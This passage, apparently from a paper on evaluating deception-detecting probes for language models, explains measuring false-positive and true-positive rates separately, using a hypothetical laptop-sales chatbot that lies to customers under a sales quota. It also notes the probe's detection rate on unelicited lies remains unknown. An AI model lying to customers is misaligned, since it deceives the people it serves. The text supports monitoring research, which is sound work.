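A developer will often have thousands of spontaneous benign replies and almost no spontaneous lies. It can then measure the FPR on replies from ordinary use and the TPR on elicited lies, as long as it reports the two separately. For the laptop chatbot, the developer might claim that the probe flags fewer than 1% of honest replies to customers and catches 60% of the lies the chatbot tells under a sales quota. The probe's TPR on lies told without a quota would still be unknown.
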